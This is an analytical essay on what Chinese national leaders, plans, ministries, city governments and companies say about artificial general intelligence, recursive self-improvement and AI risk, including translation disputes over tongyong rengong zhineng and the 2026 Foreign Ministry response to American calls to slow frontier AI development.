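# What Chinese AI companies and national leaders say about artificial general intelligence and self-improvement

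## The terms in dispute and who speaks for China on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The founders of several Chinese AI companies name it as their goal. China's national leaders talk far more about their AI Plus policy of using AI in industry, science and public services, though they have also used a phrase that many translators render as AGI. The policy analyst Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, calls this difference a puzzle. The difference matters outside China because, according to Chan, officials in Washington came to fear that the first country to reach AGI would upend the balance of power, and this fear became a key reason for American controls on exports of advanced chips.

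The Chinese statements are hard to interpret for two reasons. The usual Chinese phrase for AGI also has a more modest meaning, and the people who use it range from Xi Jinping, whose words officials across the country act on, to start-up founders who speak only for themselves.

### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Even in English, definitions of AGI vary. In an interview with Mercy Kuo, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), loosely defined AGI as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), defines it as AI that equals or outdoes people in most mental skills, including planning, reasoning and creativity, on many kinds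 of task. The interview definition concerns what a system could learn, while the report's concerns what it can do. Neither includes a test for whether a given model qualifies.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next one. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian defines RSI more strictly, as AI improving itself without human assistance. Qian reports that this has become the leading American laboratories' dominant theory of how AGI will come about.

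People often confuse RSI with a chatbot correcting its own answer. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to add up a column of expenses and gets the wrong total. The worker asks it to check, and the chatbot reworks the sum and gets it right. The answer has improved, but the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training that determine how it responds, have not changed, so the next user may get the same mistake.

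Now suppose engineers instead ask that model to find out why it makes arithmetic errors, write better training exercises and test them. They train a new model on the results, and it makes fewer errors. AI has helped build a better successor. The process becomes recursive only if the new model is also better at improving models, so that the next one arrives sooner or improves more.

Chinese has a direct equivalent for RSI, 递归自我改进 (digui ziwo gaijin), but speakers often prefer the looser "self-evolution" (自进化, zijinhua), which doesn't specify how much of the work people still do. Qian cites the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, which never mentioned RSI but described a "self-evolving closed loop" that feeds records of AI agents using tools back into training.

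### What tongyong rengong zhineng means

Rengong zhineng (人工智能) is the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence. Tongyong (通用) means "general" or "in general use", so the full phrase, tongyong rengong zhineng, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is a much less demanding standard. A chatbot that can draft a letter, summarise a contract and write some code is general-purpose, unlike a system that only recognises faces, but it can still fall well short of people at most kinds of work.

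The history of the phrase tongyong rengong zhineng favours translating it as "AGI". According to Hannas and Chang in Kuo's interview, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the English term in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang add that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the Chinese and English terms interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

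Translators have been less sure how to render the term in English. Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three versions, depending on context: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. CSET's publications also differ. Hannas and colleagues write "general artificial intelligence", while CSET's translation of a city policy, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence".

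Much of the argument concerns the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, in which the State Council, the executive branch of the Chinese government, set goals for the field up to 2030. Chan finds only one passing mention of the phrase in the plan. It comes at the end of the first of eight entries in a box of basic research topics, where it describes "mathematical models and theories". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by four specialists, translates the phrase as "common AI" rather than "AGI".

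The case for the modest reading rests on where the phrase appears. It names a subject for study, and the surrounding text doesn't describe a machine that officials intend to build. The plan's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 cover the size of the industry, breakthroughs in theory, technical standards, laws and China's standing in the world, but not human-level AI. By 2030, the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan and China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

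The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that the plan made generalisable intelligence a core research target from the start. Its evidence is the disputed phrase and a second passage calling for AI with strong powers of generalisation. But generalisation is an everyday aim in machine learning, where it means coping with data that a model has not seen. A line in the plan about intelligence whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" could also support this view, but it is about people and machines working in combination. The paper also contradicts itself by quoting the phrase from the 2017 plan and then stating that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it. The modest reading is the stronger one for 2017, and Qian accepts it even though he thinks many observers underrate Chinese interest in AGI.

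The 2023 documents are harder to classify. That April the Politburo, the party's top body of 24 senior officials, called for attention to the development of tongyong rengong zhineng. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, then explained the phrase by contrast with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. Chan infers from this that the leadership meant general-purpose AI. Yet the same passage, in Chan's own translation, equates the phrase with "strong AI", an old label for machines with human-like intelligence, and describes a system that draws on experience to solve unfamiliar problems creatively. That description is close to AGI, as is the definition Heide quotes from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which includes autonomy and creativity.

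One document can support both meanings. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote tongyong rengong zhineng. Hannas and colleagues translate one part as a call for "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", which implies that models already in use count. Another item calls for exploring new paths to tongyong rengong zhineng through robots and brain-inspired computing, which implies that nobody has achieved it yet.

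Qian's reply to the modest reading draws on the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China's central planning document to 2030. The plan mentions exploring paths to tongyong rengong zhineng and, in the next sentence, promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型, tongyong da moxing). Qian argues that because the drafters had a separate phrase for general-purpose models, readers can no longer safely assume that tongyong rengong zhineng means the same thing. This is a good argument about vocabulary, but it does not define AGI or indicate when the drafters expect it.

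The distinction also weakens some claims that Chinese officials are interested in AGI. The Jamestown Foundation treats a June 2025 meeting at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as the point when AGI entered national industrial strategy, but the line it quotes is about general and industry-specific large models. In a later policy on manufacturing, translated by CSET, officials promise the deep application of "three to five general purpose large models". Those models are products for factories to adopt, and they don't count as AGI if one accepts Qian's distinction for 2026.

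### Who is speaking, and what it commits them to

Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, and the Politburo have the most authority. Their discussions are seldom public, and the readout, an official summary published by the state news agency Xinhua, is often the only record. Some readouts come from policy meetings and others from study sessions, where outside experts lecture the leadership. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's message to the Politburo that study sessions also let Xi signal a preferred direction to industry.

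A readout commits the leadership to a direction, but seldom to a sum of money or a deadline. Its influence can be seen in what lower officials do next. According to Heide, within weeks of the April 2023 meeting, Beijing's city government had published two sets of plans to subsidise and pool compute (the computing power, chiefly from advanced chips, that trains and runs models) and to widen access to training data. The opinions of a study session's lecturer are not necessarily Xi's. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning, who has a well-developed view of AGI, briefed the April 2025 session. In the readout, translated by CSET (2025), Xi stressed self-reliance and a strong orientation toward applications. Chan notes that Xi did not mention AGI.

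The State Council and the national plans come next. State Council documents instruct the rest of the government. The AI Plus policy, in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), opens by addressing every provincial government and ministry. A five-year plan commits the state to priorities, but only loosely to methods. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the latest plan, Triolo describes modern five-year plans as high-level guidance, and CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, finds this one "long on aspirations and short on specifics". The choice of verb therefore matters, because an instruction to "explore" something requires much less of officials than an instruction to "accelerate" it, and a numerical target requires more than either.

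Ministries and local governments turn these priorities into programmes, rules and spending. Their statements tend to be the most concrete, and they bind only the issuing body's field or territory. One example is the manufacturing policy's figure of three to five models. The Jamestown Foundation records another from the eastern province of Anhui, a three-year plan for "general AI", along with a competition whose winners could receive provincial subsidies, in some cases worth millions of dollars.

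Items in state media vary in authority. A readout carried by Xinhua has the authority of the meeting it reports. A *People's Daily* article explaining a phrase is a good guide to how the party wants people to understand it, but it doesn't order officials to do anything. Other items in official newspapers carry even less weight. In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth cite a 2019 opinion piece on criminal responsibility for "AGI robots" in the *Procuratorate Daily*, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors. The piece shows that the term was in circulation, but it didn't commit anyone to anything.

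State-backed laboratories speak for their own research programmes. The best-known example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its director, Zhu Song-chun, argues that enlarging today's large models cannot produce AGI. Zhu founded the institute on that premise, so his argument also supports the case for funding it. Qian describes state-backed laboratories interpreting the AI Plus policy creatively to justify AGI research that it does not clearly call for. Public funding shows that some agency thought a scientist's work was worth paying for, but the leadership may not have adopted the scientist's opinions.

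The official authority of a statement is easiest to misjudge when the speaker is a senior scientist. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general AI by multiple paths. Hannas and colleagues cite this remark as a national-level statement. Wu is a former vice minister and the academy is a major state institution, but a remark by one of its officers does not instruct ministries as a State Council document does.

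Private companies have the least authority to speak for China. *What is AGI*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, cautions that company remarks on AGI frequently reflect personal views, because firms often have no single definition of the term. Its author has taken part in many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts. A founder's statement may commit the company to a line of research, but it does not commit the state. It may also be aimed at investors. Zhu, a critic of the companies' methods, told an interviewer that most of them use the term to raise funds. The Jamestown Foundation overlooks these limits when it cites the Alibaba chief executive's claim that AGI is a certainty as evidence of what the "Party-state" believes.

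A speaker's rank, though, indicates authority rather than knowledge. Companies build most of China's leading models, so a laboratory's founder is a better source than a Politburo readout on what the laboratory is trying to do this year.

### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

A newer source of confusion comes from the United States. President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The change does not cover statutes, and agencies need not rewrite older documents.

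The order's third section gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, according to the full text that the Hindustan Times printed under *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so the new name would apply to a spam filter as well as to systems that surpass people. Trump also asked for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days (by 28 November), but the existing one applies until a later presidential action or an act of Congress replaces it.

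Usage is still inconsistent. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms on the State Department and Department of Energy websites in December, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". In the technology industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, still means an intellect beyond human abilities.

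The risk of misreading is greatest in diplomacy. An American official who reports discussing "Super Intelligence" with China may mean chatbots, military software or AI in general, so the phrase alone is not evidence that the two governments talked about ASI. The same caution applies to statements made shortly before the order. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump urged the change at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, and that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios used the new term before the Security Council a day later.

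## What Xi Jinping and the national plans say about AGI

Xi Jinping has made three main public statements about AI: at Politburo study sessions in October 2018 and April 2025, and in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. He did not set AGI as a goal in any of them. The Chinese term for AGI, tongyong rengong zhineng, does appear in two top-level documents. One sentence in a Politburo readout of April 2023 uses it, as does one in the chapter on AI models in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. Neither sentence includes a definition, a deadline or a funding amount.

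### Xi's speeches and study sessions

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council issued its 2017 plan. Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) is a translation of the Chinese readout, which is much fuller than the official English one. In it, Xi calls AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect on the rest of the economy. He wants scientists to enter the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier and make "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs".

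Xi was talking about original research in general in that passage and did not describe a machine with human-level abilities, though it could be read as a reference to AGI. He did not mention superintelligence or self-improvement either. The nearest phrase is "autonomous operation", which he listed with human-machine cooperation among the technology's new characteristics. He spent much longer on AI's uses, including in factories, hospitals, elder care, and public security. He also asked officials to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable".

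The readout of the Politburo's second session on AI, held on 25 April 2025, doesn't mention AGI. That omission means more than it did in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. According to an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, party officials choose a lecturer whose views suit Xi's priorities and work on the lecture with that person, sometimes for months and through as many as three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually publicize views that Xi already holds, so the omission is unlikely to be an accident.

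The headline of CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) calls for being self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". The quoted phrase translates 突出应用导向 (tuchu yingyong daoxiang), literally "give prominence to an orientation toward applications". Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates it as "prioritize application-oriented development". The 2018 readout contained similar phrases about needs and problems, but as ChinaTalk points out, they appeared deep in the text. The 2025 readout mentions applications in its headline and opening summary.

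To make China self-reliant in AI, Xi asked above all for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software, so that the country would control the whole system on which its AI runs. The Chinese text, in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, also contains an admission, missing from CSET's English, that China still has weak points in basic theory and core technologies. As well as spreading existing products, Xi wanted breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, which he presented as necessary for winning "superiority" in AI.

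The readout does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments. Toner also found no mention of generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents or general-purpose AI. The readout therefore leaves out both AGI and general-purpose AI, the two possible meanings of tongyong rengong zhineng. Leaving out AGI was not necessarily a way of rejecting it, because Xi also did not name large language models, which Chinese officials were already subsidising.

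The statement closest to self-improvement is Xi's instruction to use AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research" and speed up breakthroughs in every field. That would presumably include AI research, but Xi didn't single it out, and he said nothing about models building better models.

Specialists interpret this text differently. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in the same DigiChina collection, concludes that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption rather than a race to AGI. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, sees officials as tacitly supportive of AGI, provided that it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. The ChinaTalk contributor finds no particular emphasis on AGI, but adds that nationwide compute planning and data sharing would also be needed for a push toward general intelligence. The ChinaTalk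 reading is the closest to the text. The readout supports Loke on the priority given to applications, but it contains no statement that AGI is the wrong thing to pursue, and tacit support of the kind Costigan sees would not appear in it.

Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, note in the DigiChina collection that the leadership had not called AI risks "unprecedented" before. They also note that Xi named no specific technology or danger. They think it plausible that the session covered risks from the most advanced models, but cannot confirm it.

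Xi addressed foreign delegations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and Xinhua published this speech in full instead of summarising it. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, began with questions that he said humanity must answer. The first was "How to get along with thinking machines?" The state-run Global Times, in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), gives it as "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" This question is the closest Xi came to the subject of AGI, and he moved straight on to algorithms in decision-making, ethics and the widening digital divide.

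He then made four proposals. In the second, he said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should ensure it "is always under human control". Later he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. Both comparisons imply that a person is in charge, but they don't show how people would stay in charge of a system more capable than they are. To maintain control, Xi proposed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost the same list as in 2025. The only dangers he named in that passage were abuse and malicious use. "Human control" in this sense could apply to a weapon, a hospital's diagnostic software or a future superintelligence.

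None of the four proposals mentions AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and neither does Xi's account of Chinese policy. He named the new Five-Year Plan and AI Plus but did not mention the plan's sentence on AGI. His evidence of progress was smart devices in homes, intelligent manufacturing and core "smart economy" industries worth at least 1 trillion yuan. (The 2017 plan set the same figure as a 2030 target for the core AI industry, though the two categories may not match.) His pledges were mainly for developing countries: 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, AI application centres with six groups of states, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

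Xi's speech was mainly for foreign governments, so he had good reason to talk about shared benefits. It is better evidence of how he wants other countries to see Chinese AI than of what he wants Chinese laboratories to build.

### The Politburo sentence of April 2023

Press reports that the Politburo urged attention to AGI in 2023 are correct about the wording. The Chinese readout of its 28 April meeting on the economy has a sentence that begins 要重视通用人工智能发展 (yao zhongshi tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan). Xinhua's official English version, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), translates this as "Importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence". The Chinese term can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", so Xinhua's choice is some evidence that the Politburo meant the stronger sense. A definition from the Politburo would be better evidence,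 but the readout doesn't include one.

The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on modernising industry, right after a sentence about charging stations, energy storage and power grids for electric vehicles. The readout also covers housing, local government debt, jobs for graduates and grain production. Xi chaired the meeting, but the readout attributes the sentence to the meeting as a whole. According to Heide, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted tongyong rengong zhineng.

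The verb zhongshi means to take something seriously or attach importance to it. Officials who use it give a subject official approval without telling anyone what to do. The Chinese sentence uses it twice, first about developing the technology and then about preventing its risks. Xinhua's English version translates the second half as "remaining on high alert against risks", which sounds more alarmed than the original.

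Readers at the time took the phrase to mean AGI. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* described the leaders as going public with concerns about AGI, which it defined as a more powerful version of existing AI. Zheshang Securities' *政治局会议有哪些值得关注* (2023), a Chinese broker's note from the day of the meeting, defined the phrase as machines that think like people and can serve many purposes. But the seven markets it recommended, which included smart cars, smart home appliances and smart elder care, fit a more modest definition of AGI.

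Two years later the Politburo met again to discuss the economy, on the same day as Xi's second study session on AI. The industry and technology paragraph of Xinhua's Chinese readout calls for faster implementation of AI Plus and does not mention tongyong rengong zhineng. Since both readouts come from the same kind of meeting, the change suggests that the leadership had come to prefer talking about AI and growth in terms of applications. The leaders had not necessarily given up on AGI, because the phrase returned in the Five-Year Plan less than a year later.

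### AI Plus and its adoption targets

The State Council's August 2025 opinions on AI Plus set numerical targets for how widely people and organisations should use the latest AI devices, agents and applications. The target is 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with use becoming ubiquitous by 2035. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati treats these figures as aspirations meant to show party officials and companies where the central government wants them to focus, while ministries and provinces write the detailed plans.

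Local documents support this. In July 2026 the municipal government of Chongqing, in south-western China, issued *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), its AI plan for the years to 2030. The plan repeats the national target of 90 percent and adds a local target of a core smart economy worth more than 250 billion yuan.

These targets measure how widely AI is used, not how capable it is. Officials could reach 90 percent with the models that companies already sell, if enough people had an AI phone or an AI assistant at work. And if a laboratory built a system that matched people at every kind of intellectual work, the adoption rate would not change until customers began to use it.

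The Five-Year Plan includes a box on AI Plus with six headings: science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. The examples range from forecasting energy output to AI study companions for pupils, according to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform. The entry on science, which has some bearing on self-improvement, promises new "AI-driven paradigms" for research. It lists quantum technology, life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G as the fields that should work more closely with AI, but does not list AI research itself.

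### The sentence in the Five-Year Plan

AI matters far more in the new plan than in the last one, though the clause on AGI is only six words long in Chinese. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), another collection of specialists' comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the 2021 plan.

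It reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing), which Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The Chinese could also mean a single "path", because Chinese nouns do not change in the plural. The clause was already in the draft that the government submitted to the national legislature on 5 March 2026.

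Another English version, EUCLERA's, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese contains no word for "actively". Changing "of" to "towards" also implies that nobody has reached general AI, while the Chinese does not indicate whether anyone has. For example, a 2025 report on the AI industry by the state research institute CCID uses the same two Chinese words in a chapter on the "development path" of the industry, which already exists.

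Costigan, in the 2026 DigiChina collection, translates tongyong rengong zhineng as "general-purpose AI" and argues that it describes what the tool is for, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasise human-like intelligence. Some Chinese usage supports this. In an article looking ahead to the new plan, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2024) wrote that AI had already entered a stage of tongyong rengong zhineng "represented by large models". CCID's report also uses the phrase for the large-model market. The official English is evidence against Costigan's reading, since Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in 2026, as it had in 2023. The drafters may have been content to leave the phrase ambiguous.

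The AGI clause's position in the plan gives some indication of its priority. Part Four of the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the full text of the plan, is about building a "Digital China". Its first chapter, Chapter 12, covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and the AGI clause is in the chapter's second section, on models and algorithms. That section begins with a promise to speed up breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies, then covers model design and cheaper ways of training and running models. The sentence containing the clause first encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many systems act together. The next sentence returns to practical matters, with large models for general and industrial use and "high-value application scenarios"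 to drive their improvement.

"Explore" is a cautious verb, used for ideas that the government wants to try without promising a result. In EUCLERA's English translation, officials will also explore spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren and rules on who owns the output of AI. The plan uses much stronger language where its drafters thought the need was urgent. It promises "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies, but not for AGI.

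The plan also promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", at the end of the brain science entry in its box of frontier research projects. The AI entry in the same box covers chips, software, model design, interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does) and data security, but doesn't mention AGI. Costigan describes the clause in Chapter 12 as the closest the plan gets to AGI, but the brain science line is arguably closer, because "build" is a firmer commitment than "explore". Its goal is vaguer, though, since a brain-inspired system could be a research platform of quite limited ability, and the rest of the entry is mainly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

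The plan has 20 main indicators, and none is specific to AI. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries. The government classes eight of the 20 as binding and the rest as "anticipatory", meaning that it expects to reach them.

| Goal in the plan | Commitment to 2030 | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | "Explore" development paths | No figure, date or test |
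| Core digital industries | 12.5% of GDP, up from 10.5% in 2024 | Anticipatory indicator |
| Research and development spending | Growth of more than 7% a year | Anticipatory indicator |
| Fine-particle air pollution in cities | Below 27 micrograms per cubic metre, down from 28 | Binding indicator |
| 5G-Advanced networks | 500,000 new base stations | Project with a figure |
| Nuclear fusion | Burning-plasma experiments with deuterium and tritium | Named experiments, no figure |

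Fusion is the fairest comparison with AGI, because nobody can be sure when either will work. The plan still names particular fusion experiments and engineering problems, such as the tritium fuel cycle, but it names nothing comparable for AGI. One possible exception is a promise, in the section on computing infrastructure, to study the feasibility of ultra-large computing clusters. An AGI project would need such clusters, but so would a growing number of ordinary users, and the same section also covers cutting the cost of compute for small firms.

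The plan's chapters on AI have no section on self-improvement. The closest wording is in a box on new industries, where an entry on robots promises "collaborative training and evolution" across virtual and physical worlds. This describes robots learning from simulations and real surroundings, and doesn't suggest that they would design their successors. The chapter on regulation promises a system for managing AI risk from development to use, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the problems it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

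The government's 2026 work report, which the legislature received alongside the plan, does not mention AGI, according to Costigan. She infers that AGI is a longer-term interest, important enough for a five-year document but not for a one-year one. The difference between the two documents is good evidence for this. Her other reason, that "pathways" suggests a long road, depends more on the translation.

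*What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by Kendra Schaefer, head of technology research at the research firm Trivium China, offers two explanations for the cautious verb "explore". Leaders may doubt that making today's models larger is the only route to more general AI, or they may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Both are plausible, and the neighbouring references to embodied and swarm intelligence fit the first. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, is less charitable. It argues that giving AGI half a sentence in a 140-page document showed that the drafters did not understand how important it would be. The clause is too short to decide between these explanations. It also doesn't support the post's title, because "explore" falls well short of declaring that China will develop AGI.

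### Was it the first official mention?

Schaefer also describes the clause as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document, but the 2023 readout used the same Chinese phrase almost three years earlier. Xinhua gave the phrase the same English translation, and the readout came from a more powerful body than the ministries that draft plans.

The claim can hold if "policy document" excludes readouts. That distinction is reasonable because the plan, unlike a readout, is a formal programme that the legislature adopts and the whole government works from. But the 2017 plan was also a major national policy document by any definition, and it contains the phrase. Even if the phrase meant something more modest then, "first" depends on an interpretation of the two texts, and "explicit" is too strong.

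The phrase tongyong rengong zhineng seems to have become more prominent. In 2017 it was a detail in a box of research topics, and in 2026 it was in the main text of the country's central plan. But the wording around it hasn't become more ambitious. In 2023 the Politburo attached importance to developing it, as if development were already under way. In 2026 the planners promised only to explore how to develop it.

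### What city governments had already written

City officials had been using the phrase much more freely. The city of Beijing put it in the titles of both its 2023 sets of plans, almost three years before it appeared in the Five-Year Plan.

The Beijing documents also contain practical details that the national texts lack. According to Heide, a partnership between Alibaba's cloud company and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center was to provide the subsidised compute. A "data partnership" began with nine members, including the city's data centre. Officials wanted independent non-profit bodies to devise tests for models, and regulators to assess the security of any model that could influence public opinion on a large scale. They also asked for research on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what its users want. Most of these measures would help any company that trains large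 models, whether or not it was aiming for human-level AI.

Beijing later used the term even more loosely. The World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards AGI", 2026) says that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence unveiled a virtual little girl, Tong Tong, in 2024. The institute presented her as the world's first "general intelligent person", and the city government included her in its work report that year. Her inclusion shows that city leaders were proud of the project, but it is not an assessment of what the system can do.

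Chongqing's planners have come closest to the language of self-improvement. The contents page of the Chongqing Development and Reform Commission's draft AI Plus plan, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, lists a section on speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of agents (智能体内生进化, zhinengti neisheng jinhua), after sections on compute, data and models. The term resembles the "self-evolution" that Chinese laboratories talk about, and neither term makes clear how much of the work humans would do.

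## What ministries and diplomats say about AI risk and calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticising "fear-mongering", but neither accepted nor explicitly refused a slowdown. The same weekend, China's minister of state security listed six dangers of AI, which did not include a system escaping human control. Chinese officials and state researchers have written about that danger elsewhere, mostly in texts that companies are not required to follow.

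### The Foreign Ministry's reply of 14 September

Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesperson, took the question at a regular Monday briefing. Over the weekend, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all urged AI companies to slow work on frontier (most capable) models, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American national security. The question, as the Global Times described it, covered both the calls to slow down and Amodei's security argument, so Guo could choose which to answer.

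Guo called AI "a consequential technology for the well-being of all humanity" and asked all parties to promote its "open and inclusive development". Guo added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance and serve nobody's interest.

Guo's reply did not address whether China would restrain its own companies, whether it would do so if American companies slowed first, or whether frontier models are dangerous enough to justify restraint. It is also unclear whether by fear-mongering he meant warnings about AI or warnings about China. The Global Times paraphrase, "spreading threat narratives", fits warnings about China better. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, also presents the remark as a response to Amodei's essay, which argued for keeping advanced chips from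 China. On that reading, Guo was defending his country against an accusation and expressed no view on how fast anyone should build AI.

Some headlines went further than Guo did. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presents China as having turned the proposal down. Guo's tone and the praise for "development" make that a fair guess, but they don't confirm it.

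Much of Guo's reply was also standard language. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, told reporters that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The ministry was using such language three months before the executives spoke, so Guo's words are weak evidence of a considered position on a slowdown. He also had a reason not to refuse outright, because Xi and Trump expected to discuss AI ten days later.

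### The charge of containment

The day before, a Global Times editorial had been much blunter, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) quotes the newspaper at greater length as saying that the essay's real aim was to preserve American dominance by holding back Chinese AI through technological barriers and a monopoly on rules. Guo, speaking for the government, did not repeat the accusation.

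The charge has some basis, since Amodei wanted both a slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China. If both countries stopped where they were, the one ahead would stay ahead. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quoted the analyst Poe Zhao in July as saying that the United States still had a clear lead in advanced chips and frontier computing. But the editorial's argument is about who would gain from a slowdown, so a reader could accept all of it and still think frontier AI is dangerous enough that both countries should slow down on fairer terms.

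In the Los Angeles Times report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what Chinese cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting Chinese access to frontier compute. Neither Guo nor the editorial proposed terms that China would accept.

The two governments were already quarrelling about access to technology. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. It called the accusation groundless, said distillation was common among AI companies, and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. After that exchange, officials in Beijing had little reason to treat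 an American proposal on the pace of AI as purely a safety measure.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and head of its main civilian intelligence agency, published a long article in the state magazine *China Cyberspace* on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes it as the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees the security risks of AI. Exame found no mention of the calls to slow down in the article and no sign that it was coordinated with Amodei's essay. It is very unlikely to have been a reply, because a minister's long magazine article would take more than a day to write and publish.

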